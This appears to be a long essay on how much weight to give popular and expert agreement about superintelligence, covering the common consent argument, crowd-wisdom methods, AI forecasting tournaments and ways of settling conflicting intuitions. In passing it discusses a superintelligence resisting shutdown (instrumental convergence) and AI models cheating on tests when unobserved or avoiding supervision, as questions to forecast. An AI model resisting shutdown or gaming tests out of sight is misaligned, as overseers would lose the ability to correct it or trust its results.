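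When people share a faculty, additional opinions add little to the first, which is only as good as the faculty itself. For example, we trust a thousand witnesses who all saw a bus, even though they share a visual system, because daily life shows that eyesight is good at detecting buses. One sober witness would have been nearly as good. Our way of modelling minds has a good record with humans but no record with superintelligence.

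Researchers could look for a shared error by asking people to predict how a new AI system will behave, waiting for the results, and calculating how strongly the errors correlate. They could also ask about two systems that behave in opposite ways. If people make the same confident prediction for both, their agreement depends on the people rather than the systems, and its likelihood ratio is 1.

It would be harder to show that evolution was responsible. We could compare people who grew up with films about robots to people who have seen very few. If both groups made the same errors, that would suggest a cause more basic than films, though not necessarily evolution. But we don't need to know the cause to decide how much weight to give the agreement, because shared errors don't cancel out, whether they come from evolution or from films like *The Terminator*.

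### The argument from common consent

People have long treated widespread agreement as evidence about a superior mind. According to the common consent argument, God probably exists, since so many people believe in God. A character in Plato's *Laws* offers it as proof that gods exist, and Cicero and Calvin endorsed versions of it. John Stuart Mill did not accept it, but wrote that no argument for God was more commonly invoked. *The Common Consent Argument* notes that people now mostly mention it as an example of the bandwagon fallacy.

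The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks the common consent argument for God's existence deserves more credit than it gets. In *Consensus Gentium*, Kelly (2011) examines a modest version, which holds that widespread belief in God is significant evidence that God exists, though other evidence might outweigh it. He suggests asking what best explains the agreement. If ten people separately work out a hard sum and all get 138, the best explanation is that 138 is correct. If one person did the sum and the other nine copied it, the nine copies add no evidence, and someone more reliable than that one person should trust their own answer instead.

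People's opinions can lack independence even when nobody has copied anyone else. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that if we know two people will respond to evidence in the same way, their agreement is only one piece of evidence, even if they have never had any contact. A shared way of modelling minds would create exactly this situation.

Kelly thinks the best objection to the common consent argument is that believers didn't reach their belief independently, since most learned their religion from other people. He replies on the argument's behalf that fairly isolated peoples arrived at similar beliefs, and that many people keep their belief through years of experience and reflection when they could have dropped it. He also thinks the argument would be weaker if belief in God were innate, because evolution could then explain the agreement without assuming that God exists.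 A belief that everyone had formed in response to experience would be harder to explain away.

We can also ask what explains agreement about superintelligence. Suppose nearly everyone expects a superintelligence to try to keep existing. They may have followed Bostrom's reasoning that continuing to exist helps with almost any goal, or they may want to live and assume that everything else does too. We could ask them about a machine whose only goal is to be switched off by noon. If they expect that machine to try to keep existing as well, the second explanation is better, and their agreement is poor evidence.

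Kelly's two replies would be weak here. No isolated peoples have formed views about superintelligence, and most people who have a view met the idea through the same few books, films and companies. These views are also recent, so they have had little chance to be tested against experience.

If God exists, he could have caused people to believe in him, but a superintelligence that nobody has built can't have caused anyone's beliefs about it. Agreement about superintelligence can be evidence only if people are responding to something that will also shape it, such as how planning works or how developers train AI. Astronomers' agreement about the next eclipse is evidence because they know the present orbits that will produce it. Someone who cites a majority view about superintelligence should therefore be able to say what the majority knows about the things that will shape it.

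Kelly reaches no firm conclusion about God. He has little confidence in any existing attempt to explain religious belief away, but points out that even an unproven rival explanation can greatly weaken an inference from agreement. Projection is a more serious rival explanation than most, because experiments have found it in people's predictions about existing machines.

### Whether to defer to informed people

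Suppose someone has studied the arguments about superintelligence and then learns that most other informed people disagree with their conclusion. On one view, they should move close to the average opinion, because they have no special reason to think they are the one who got it right. Mill held something like the opposite view. He called other people's opinions "but second-hand evidence" and thought they should prompt a thinker to find and weigh the reasons behind them.

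A simple case shows why even a better-informed person should usually move a little. I see ten draws from an urn of black and white balls, and seven are black. You see six other draws, and two are black. My estimate of 70% black is better informed than your estimate of 33%, but the best estimate from all 16 draws is 9 out of 16, or 56%. Kelly also cites the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where the studio audience picked the right answer 91% of the time and the expert friend whom contestants could phone was right about 65% of the time. (Contestants may have used the two kinds of help on questions of different difficulty.)

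Once I have seen your six draws, your estimate gives me no more evidence unless I might have miscounted. The dispute is mostly about how to treat the possibility of such a mistake when the evidence consists of arguments.

In a 2016 talk published on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski argues that people should distrust their own judgment of persuasive arguments. He imagines visitors in robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, the listener can't refute them and is completely convinced. A listener who considers only the arguments, which Cegłowski calls the inside view, should join them. But on the outside view they are probably a cult, because they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Cegłowski also borrows an idea from the blogger Scott Alexander, who read several alternative histories of the world and found each one convincing. Since they contradicted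 each other, Alexander concluded that he couldn't trust his sense of being convinced. Cegłowski thinks very clever people may be especially prone to strange beliefs about AI and especially good at spreading them.

If a person would find an argument convincing whether or not its conclusion was true, being convinced is not evidence for the conclusion, and they have to rely on something else. Cegłowski doesn't recommend averaging everyone's opinions, though.

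The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* in 2017. The reply accepts that it is reasonable to start out suspicious of an idea that looks cranky. But it holds that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that once we have examined someone's argument, it no longer matters much who they are. Many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason lost, because whether their plane would fly depended on physics and engineering.

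MIRI also says that a useful argument should work better when its conclusion is true than when it is false. Suppose the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives. Critics could have replied that almost nobody who says such a thing is right, but they could have said the same to anyone who made that claim, so the reply doesn't distinguish Borlaug from a crank. Someone who always reasons this way will miss every unprecedented event. MIRI considers that acceptable when experiments are cheap, but a fatal flaw when they aren't.

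Each side is in effect accusing the other of using evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Both can be right, depending on who is listening. Suppose 100 groups make startling claims and five of the claims are true. An easily persuaded listener is convinced by all five true claims and 57 of the 95 false ones, so a claim that convinces them has an 8% chance of being true. A more careful listener is convinced by the five true claims and five false ones, so a claim that convinces them has a 50% chance of being true. The first listener should therefore give little weight to being convinced, but the second would lose good evidence by ignoring the arguments and giving every claim the same 5% chance.

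Most people don't know which kind of listener they are, but Alexander's experience suggests a test. They can read the best case for each side of a dispute and notice whether they end up agreeing with whichever they read last. If they do, they should rely heavily on other people's judgment in that subject.

Screening off is complete only for someone who never misjudges an argument. As Kelly says in answer to Mill, other people's verdicts on the same evidence help us check whether we have read it correctly. If nine people separately get the same answer to a sum and I get a different one, I have probably made a mistake, even if I am the best of the ten at arithmetic. The best reply on MIRI's side is that the nine have to work separately. If they all took their answer from one confident colleague, or all made the mistake that the question invites, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence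 than nine. The average is also informative only if some people do the sum themselves instead of deferring to it.

Informed opinion about superintelligence is evidence even for someone who has examined the arguments, but it doesn't justify full deference. It deserves more weight if the people who hold it know the arguments, reached their views independently and have a good forecasting record.

People can also defer on only some parts of a question. MIRI lists five claims that support its position, and says it would have more sympathy for Cegłowski's position if it stopped believing any of them. One is that human empathy relies partly on special features of the brain that a general problem solver wouldn't need. Another is that companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents. A reader could defer to neuroscientists on the claim about empathy and to economists on the claim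 about companies, since both groups can test some of what they say, and still judge for themselves whether the five claims together support MIRI's conclusion.

### The answer more popular than people predicted

Majorities can also be wrong because the people who know the answer are outnumbered. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city in that state. The minority who say no mostly know that the capital is Harrisburg. Asking people how confident they are doesn't help, because the two groups are about equally confident.

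Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each person for their answer and for the percentage of people they think will agree with it. They then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it isn't the most popular. When people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority, so "no", the correct answer, got more votes than predicted.

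A simple model shows why this works. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People know these two percentages and start out thinking the two cases are equally likely, so each treats their own hunch as weak evidence. Someone inclined to say yes raises the chance that Philadelphia is the capital to 60%, and so predicts 78% yes votes. Someone inclined to say no lowers the chance to 20% and predicts 66%. The average prediction is about 73%, but only 60% vote yes because Philadelphia isn't the capital. The correct answer, "no", is therefore surprisingly popular, with 40% of the vote instead of the predicted 27%.

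Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items and found that it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. In one test, art professionals judged the prices of twentieth-century works. They all knew that expensive works are rare, so they leaned towards low prices, and the majority vote counted this one fact many times. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

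The method from Prelec and colleagues seems promising for questions about superintelligence, where majority opinion may also reflect one shared assumption counted many times. The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, and they say it can handle claims nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy. But they guarantee only the best answer given the evidence people have, and they warn that this evidence may be misleading.

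In the model, the method works because people vote differently depending on whether Philadelphia is the capital. Suppose 80% of people would say a superintelligence would be kind, whether or not it would be, because nobody has seen one. People who understood this would predict 80%, and neither answer would be surprisingly popular. In a real survey, one answer probably would be surprisingly popular, but only because people had misjudged public opinion. For example, if news coverage led them to overestimate how many others fear AI, "kind" would be surprisingly popular even if a superintelligence would be cruel.

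The method is more likely to work on questions where some people know something relevant and also know that most others don't. For example, a researcher may have seen how a certain kind of training changes a model's behaviour, and expect the public to guess wrong. A fair trial would use questions about AI systems that developers will release within the year, such as whether a new model will cheat on a certain test when nobody seems to be watching. If the surprisingly popular answers were right more often than the majority's, that would be some reason to try the method on more distant questions, though it could still only reveal knowledge that somebody already had.

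## How expert majorities have done at predicting AI

Some majority forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It also recruited 89 superforecasters, people selected for a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

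### Four results in AI

Three of the questions were about how well language models would score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The benchmarks were MATH (math competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

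| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On average, the superforecasters gave these results a probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

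The last column is a likelihood ratio that compares the two groups as if each were a theory about AI. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have missed all of them. If the results were as strongly correlated as possible, the chance of getting all four would be the chance of the least likely one, the gold medal, and the ratio would be only 3.7. The experts did better, but possibly only because they better judged how fast language models would improve.

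The olympiad question may also exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. The question was about when AI would succeed at the olympiad, so it could be scored early only if AI succeeded early. If AI had kept failing, the question would still be open and unscored. The benchmark questions don't have this bias, because the institute asked for scores at set dates.

Later forecasts had similar problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

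Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports more mixed results. It singles out Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, as the exception, with a median forecast 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had said the test would be hard but had not extrapolated from earlier scores. Others had misjudged AI companies rather than AI capabilities, expecting the companies to avoid reporting high scores because these might attract scrutiny.

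### How the same people did outside AI

The tournament's forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating its progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

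So the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. They may have known something about AI that the superforecasters didn't. Or people who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, and so look well informed whenever progress is fast. Six results are too few to tell which explanation is right. The same doubt applies to the company leaders in Todd's comparison, who may have done well only because they always predict rapid progress.

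Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But in research from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, described in the UCLA Anderson Review, social scientists predicted the pandemic's effects on society little better than laypeople did.

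Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Taking the median also could not correct the group's shared expectation that AI would improve slowly.

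### Accuracy and views about extinction

One purpose of the tournament was to find out whether people who are good at short-range forecasts hold different views about humanity's survival. If they did, we might give their views more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks, and none was statistically significant.

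This is weaker evidence than it may seem. With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and views on extinction is 0.3. A score on 38 questions partly reflects luck. If that score has a correlation of only 0.5 with lasting skill, the observed correlation would be about 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, which the study could easily have missed. Still, nobody can use these results to claim that the best forecasters agree with them. The institute plans to repeat the comparison in 2030, when more questions resolve.

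### A panel that forecasts every month

In June 2025 the institute started a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The median expert predicted that by 2030 generative AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States, up from about 4% in late 2024. Most of the panel rejected the predictions of company leaders, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

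The median doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. But computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, and the superforecasters mostly agreed with them, though they expected slightly less progress. This agreement is less reassuring if all these groups relied on the same news about AI.

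The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked the experts what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030. The average answer for the scenario with rapid progress was 23%, one of the panel's best-known figures, and the institute wrongly reported it as the chance that the average expert gave to that scenario. If every expert were certain that 23 out of 100 panelists would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, though they would all be sure that most of the panel would choose something else. The institute revised its report after readers objected, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

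In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first survey, about how important AI will have become by 2040. Answers use a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century) and agriculture at level 9 (a technology of the millennium). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them.

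Individual estimates moved in both directions around these averages. After the same nine months of news, about 15% of participants had raised their estimate by more than one point and 11% had lowered theirs by more than one point. The upward shift in the average doesn't show that the first estimates were unreasonable, because good forecasters revise whenever they learn something. Upward revisions in survey after survey would be a bad sign, because forecasters who can predict that they will soon expect more from AI should expect more from it now.

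In the early accuracy results, forecasts were again too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, about three more than the median forecast for 2026. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

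The experts' forecast for longer programming tasks also looked low within weeks. The research group METR measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. When the April 2026 survey began, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

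### The Riemann hypothesis and the 60% forecast

In August and September 2025 the panel estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, mathematicians verified the proof by computer the next day. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid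 flow. The Clay Institute described that problem as "apparently" settled.

The experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve the problem by 2040, and the fact that it did so in 2026 doesn't refute their forecast. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 60% forecast gets 0.16 here, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.04 for one of 80%.

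The early date doesn't refute the 60% either. Suppose a panel makes the same forecasts about ten unrelated problems and its probabilities are exactly right. We should expect AI to have solved one of the ten by the end of 2027 and six by 2040. Someone who looked in 2027 only at the solved problem would conclude that the panel had been far too pessimistic. As with the olympiad, only an early success can settle a forecast for 2040 in 2026.

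The date does test the probabilities for earlier years. If we take "10% by 2027" as the median expert's estimate for the proof itself, that expert considered a proof by then unlikely. The proof favours a forecaster who had said 50% over the median expert by 5 to 1, the ratio of their probabilities. One such surprise wouldn't mean much, but the timing adds to a pattern, because the panel and the tournament had also underestimated AI on the olympiad, three benchmarks and hard programming problems. These results are related, so we shouldn't count them as separate pieces of evidence.

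However, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the institute's question counts a problem as solved when the Clay Institute says so, not when the proof appears. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. For the one prize it has awarded, the process took more than seven years. Mayland therefore put 2% on 2027, 40% on 2030 and 80% on 2040.

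Under these rules the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", even though AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Mayland will get an excellent score for 2027, while an expert who said 50% because they expected the proof will get a poor one. At least half of the experts said 10% or more, which suggests that many of them did not apply the two-year rule strictly.

The rule also changes what the 20% for 2030 means. Someone who had read the rules would know that a solution must be published by the end of 2028 to be accepted by the end of 2030. If they gave the Clay Institute only a 50% chance of accepting it that quickly, their 20% would imply a 40% chance of a published proof by the end of 2028, and we would have much less reason to call them too pessimistic. Even the eventual official answer is uncertain. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International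 Business Times, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said the prize rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

The panelists' written reasons may be more informative than their forecasts. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter 10% or less. Many with low forecasts doubted that current kinds of system could produce the deep new ideas such a problem needs, and several said that AI would require an entirely new architecture. Those arguments now look weaker. Many with high forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier-Stokes. They were right to expect an early success, but it was OpenAI that announced the Navier-Stokes solution, and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis.

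### Who counts as an expert

The tournament's superforecasters qualified by their record, mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics. For the panel, Murphy and colleagues looked for the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Choosing prominent experts is a sensible way to find out what governments are likely to hear, but prominence doesn't measure accuracy. Neither group had experience with a superintelligence.

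Many AI experts may not have met the main arguments about superintelligence either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. To qualify, a person needed a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or one accepted paper. Field asked how well they knew various terms, and counted the people who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it:

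| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make an AI pursue the aims its developers intend | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AIs whose work people can't easily check | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different final goals leading to the same intermediate aims, such as survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want if they knew more and thought better | 77% |
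| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples | 43% |

According to the paper's abstract, however, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That can't be right if 63% knew at most the name, because the other 37% must have heard of it. On either figure, most of these experts knew little or nothing about it under that name. Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's argument about intermediate aims, and one of the main reasons people give for expecting a superintelligence to resist being switched off.

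But people can know an idea without knowing what specialists call it. Empirical risk minimisation describes roughly what most machine learning does, yet 43% of these experts had at most heard the term, though most of them had probably used the method. Similarly, some of the 63% may have thought about whether a machine would protect itself to finish its task. Field's figures are therefore better evidence of how many experts had read the AI safety literature than of how many had considered its arguments.

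The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the safety terms. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out. How Field recruited participants also contributed to the pattern, since there were only about ten safety researchers and most came from a single AI safety fellowship programme. The response rate was also low, and people with strong opinions about AI risk may have been more likely to answer.

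Field found two clusters of belief among experts. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own. Views on whether we can always turn AIs off depended on which experts were asked. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3, academics 2.9 and people in industry 2.7.

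What experts appear to believe also depends on which statement we quote. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But people who worry about these risks and people who dismiss them could both cite the survey as proof that experts agree with them.

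Someone who hasn't met an argument can't judge it, which is a reason to count only people who have studied the arguments about superintelligence. But this would select those who were already worried, because few people spend years on a danger they consider imaginary. A poll of theologians on whether God exists has the same problem. Counting only people who build AI systems has a different problem, since their experience is with systems that are not superintelligent, and many of them have careers that depend on the technology. A reasonable compromise is to ask each group about what it has been able to check, and treat its opinion on everything else as that of an informed outsider.

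### From capabilities to motives

The record so far is almost entirely about what AI can do. It is a reason to discount confident predictions that some ability is decades away, especially if they are based only on a feeling that the task is too hard for a machine. It is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want. A forecaster can be right about olympiad medals by extending a trend in test scores, but nobody has comparable measurements of how systems' motives change as they become more capable, up to superintelligence.

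Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts forecasting AI's economic effects disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore not resolve most of their disagreement. Economists can study earlier technologies, but people who disagree about a superintelligence's motives have less evidence to use.

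Experts' record at predicting capabilities can still affect someone's estimate of the danger, by changing how likely they think very capable AI is. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

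Suppose someone accepts both figures, ignores the scenarios in between, and thinks that rapid progress has a 25% chance. Their overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If they raise the 25% to 75% because experts have a record of underestimating AI, the overall estimate doubles to 8%. Even if they become certain of rapid progress, the estimate can't go above 10% unless they also change their mind about what the resulting AI would do, or what people would do with it. Nothing has happened yet that would test the 10% figure, and the experts who gave it have no record on questions of that kind.

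The company leaders' better record on the pace of AI has the same limit. They see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, which gave them some advantage in predicting the pace but is little help in predicting whether a superintelligence would keep the aims its developers gave it.

Only forecasts of how AI systems behave when they could gain by cheating or avoiding supervision would show how well experts predict AI motives. The panel's questions about harm are only slightly more relevant than its questions about benchmarks. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The causes forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Either could happen without the AI having any aim of its own, so experts could forecast such events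 perfectly without knowing what a superintelligence would want.

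## How to settle a conflict between intuitions

Suppose two people have read the same arguments and forecasts. One feels sure that a superintelligence would come to care about people, and the other feels sure that it wouldn't. Neither has a record of predicting such minds. Philosophers have developed several procedures for conflicts like this, whether between two people or within one person.

### Reflective equilibrium

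John Rawls described the best-known procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start with their judgments about particular cases and look for general principles that fit them. Where the two conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they continue until everything fits. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Knight's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes the procedure as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

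For example, someone may feel that deleting a chess program is fine but that deleting a machine that begs them not to is wrong. The principle "never delete a machine that asks you not to" fits both judgments. But it would also protect a talking doll with a recorded plea, and they don't mind taking out the doll's batteries. So they try another principle, that it is wrong to delete a machine that can suffer. This fits all three cases if the begging machine can suffer. If they learn that it can't, they may give up their original judgment about it.

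Rawls counted only "considered" judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain from the answer. He also left out hesitant judgments, but Knight gives an example of how leaving them out could backfire. Someone with far-right views may feel slightly drawn to equality and liberty, and if they ignore that feeling because it is weak, the method may only make their far-right views more consistent.

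A consistent set of beliefs can be false. People who start with prejudices may end up only making them consistent with each other, and people who start with different beliefs may never agree. Even the order in which they consider the cases could affect their conclusions, as it did for the philosophers who judged the runaway boxcar.

Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, answers this kind of objection by distinguishing narrow from wide equilibrium. In a narrow equilibrium, people find principles that match their initial judgments, making only minor corrections to those judgments. In a wide one, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant scientific theories, and may revise any judgment.

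Daniels also requires the background theories to have some support of their own. Suppose someone feels that no brilliant machine would count sand, and concludes that intelligence brings wisdom. To back this up, they cite a theory that all highly intelligent minds end up with similar values. If they believe the theory only because they can't imagine a brilliant machine counting sand, it adds nothing to their case. Experiments on how training shapes an AI's goals could give the theory independent support.

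This is a good answer for predictions, because a wide equilibrium has to fit the evidence. It is less complete for values. Knight points out that even the most elegant theory affects the result only if the person finds it convincing, so someone unmoved by every argument against cruelty could be in equilibrium. But any other way of settling questions of value would also have to start from something people find convincing.

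### Comparing where the intuitions came from

Another procedure is to ask what caused each intuition and give less weight to the one whose cause has less to do with the truth. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues this way about cases like the boxcar. In experiments he ran with colleagues, 31% of people approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, while 63% approved of flipping a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. He dies for the same purpose either way. Greene concludes that the feeling against pushing is partly a reaction to using physical force on someone, and that we should trust it less.

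The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the experiments can't support this conclusion alone. Greene also needs the premise that physical force makes no moral difference, and that premise is an intuition. Anyone who accepts it could have used it without an experiment. Greene's defenders can reply that people often don't know what they are reacting to, so they had no reason to apply the premise until they learned from the experiment that they were reacting to physical force. That seems right, but people still have to judge for themselves whether the cause of their reaction is morally relevant.

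When an intuition is a prediction, whether its cause has anything to do with the truth is a factual question. But people mostly look for suspicious causes behind intuitions they don't share. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe may be repeating an old religious story about the end of the world. Someone who doesn't may be used to the world carrying on, or may work for an AI company. Such explanations are easy to invent and hard to test. To be fair, we should ask whether people would have each intuition even if it were false. If they would in both cases, neither intuition helps settle the conflict.

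### Weighting by reliability

If we know how reliable two conflicting intuitions are, we can use both. Suppose the auction expert feels that a painting is genuine, and her less skilled colleague feels that it is a forgery. Her feeling has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of "genuine", and his has a ratio of 45/55, or about 0.82. If their errors are independent, the combined ratio is about 3.3, which raises a 50% prior to 77%, whereas counting each feeling as one vote would give a tie.

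But people seldom have such figures for the conflicts that trouble them most. They may then judge other people's reliability by whether those people agree with them, which assumes their own view is right. The obvious substitute is a track record on related questions. So far this hasn't helped with the dispute over AI and extinction, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about long-term risk.

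Rough likelihood ratios are sometimes enough to show which way we should update. Suppose one intuition's likelihood ratio is between 2 and 5, and the conflicting intuition's is between 0.8 and 1. The combined ratio is then between 1.6 and 5, so a 50% prior rises to somewhere between 62% and 83%. For superintelligence, even a rough range needs a defence, such as the earlier argument that expectations about means and ends should carry over to a machine better than expectations about boredom.

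### Disagreeing with an equal

Philosophers call someone your epistemic peer on a question if they are as well informed about it as you are and as good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen (2007), you and some friends are splitting a restaurant bill. You work out that each of you owes $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Most people think you should become much less confident in your answer.

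Adam Elga's equal-weight view, also from 2007, explains why. Before dinner, I would have said that if we disagreed, each of us was equally likely to be right. Now that we do disagree, I have no new reason to favour myself. I can't cite my own calculation as a reason, because that is what we disagree about. If my friend had said $450 each, more than the whole bill, I could have kept my answer, because I would have said beforehand that anyone who gives an absurd answer has probably made a mistake.

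Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and I say 20% while you say 80%. If we split the difference, we both end up at 50%, even though I read the evidence correctly. If we had both misread it, and I had said 70% and you 90%, we would end up at 80%, treating our two mistakes as good evidence. Kelly thinks we should consider both the evidence and each other's opinions, so the person who read the evidence correctly may be entitled to move less.

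That advice is hard to follow, because both people think they read the evidence correctly. Kelly can answer that a standard may be correct even if people can't always tell whether they meet it. His account seems better as a description of how well the evidence supports a belief, and Elga's seems better as advice for someone who can't tell who made the mistake.

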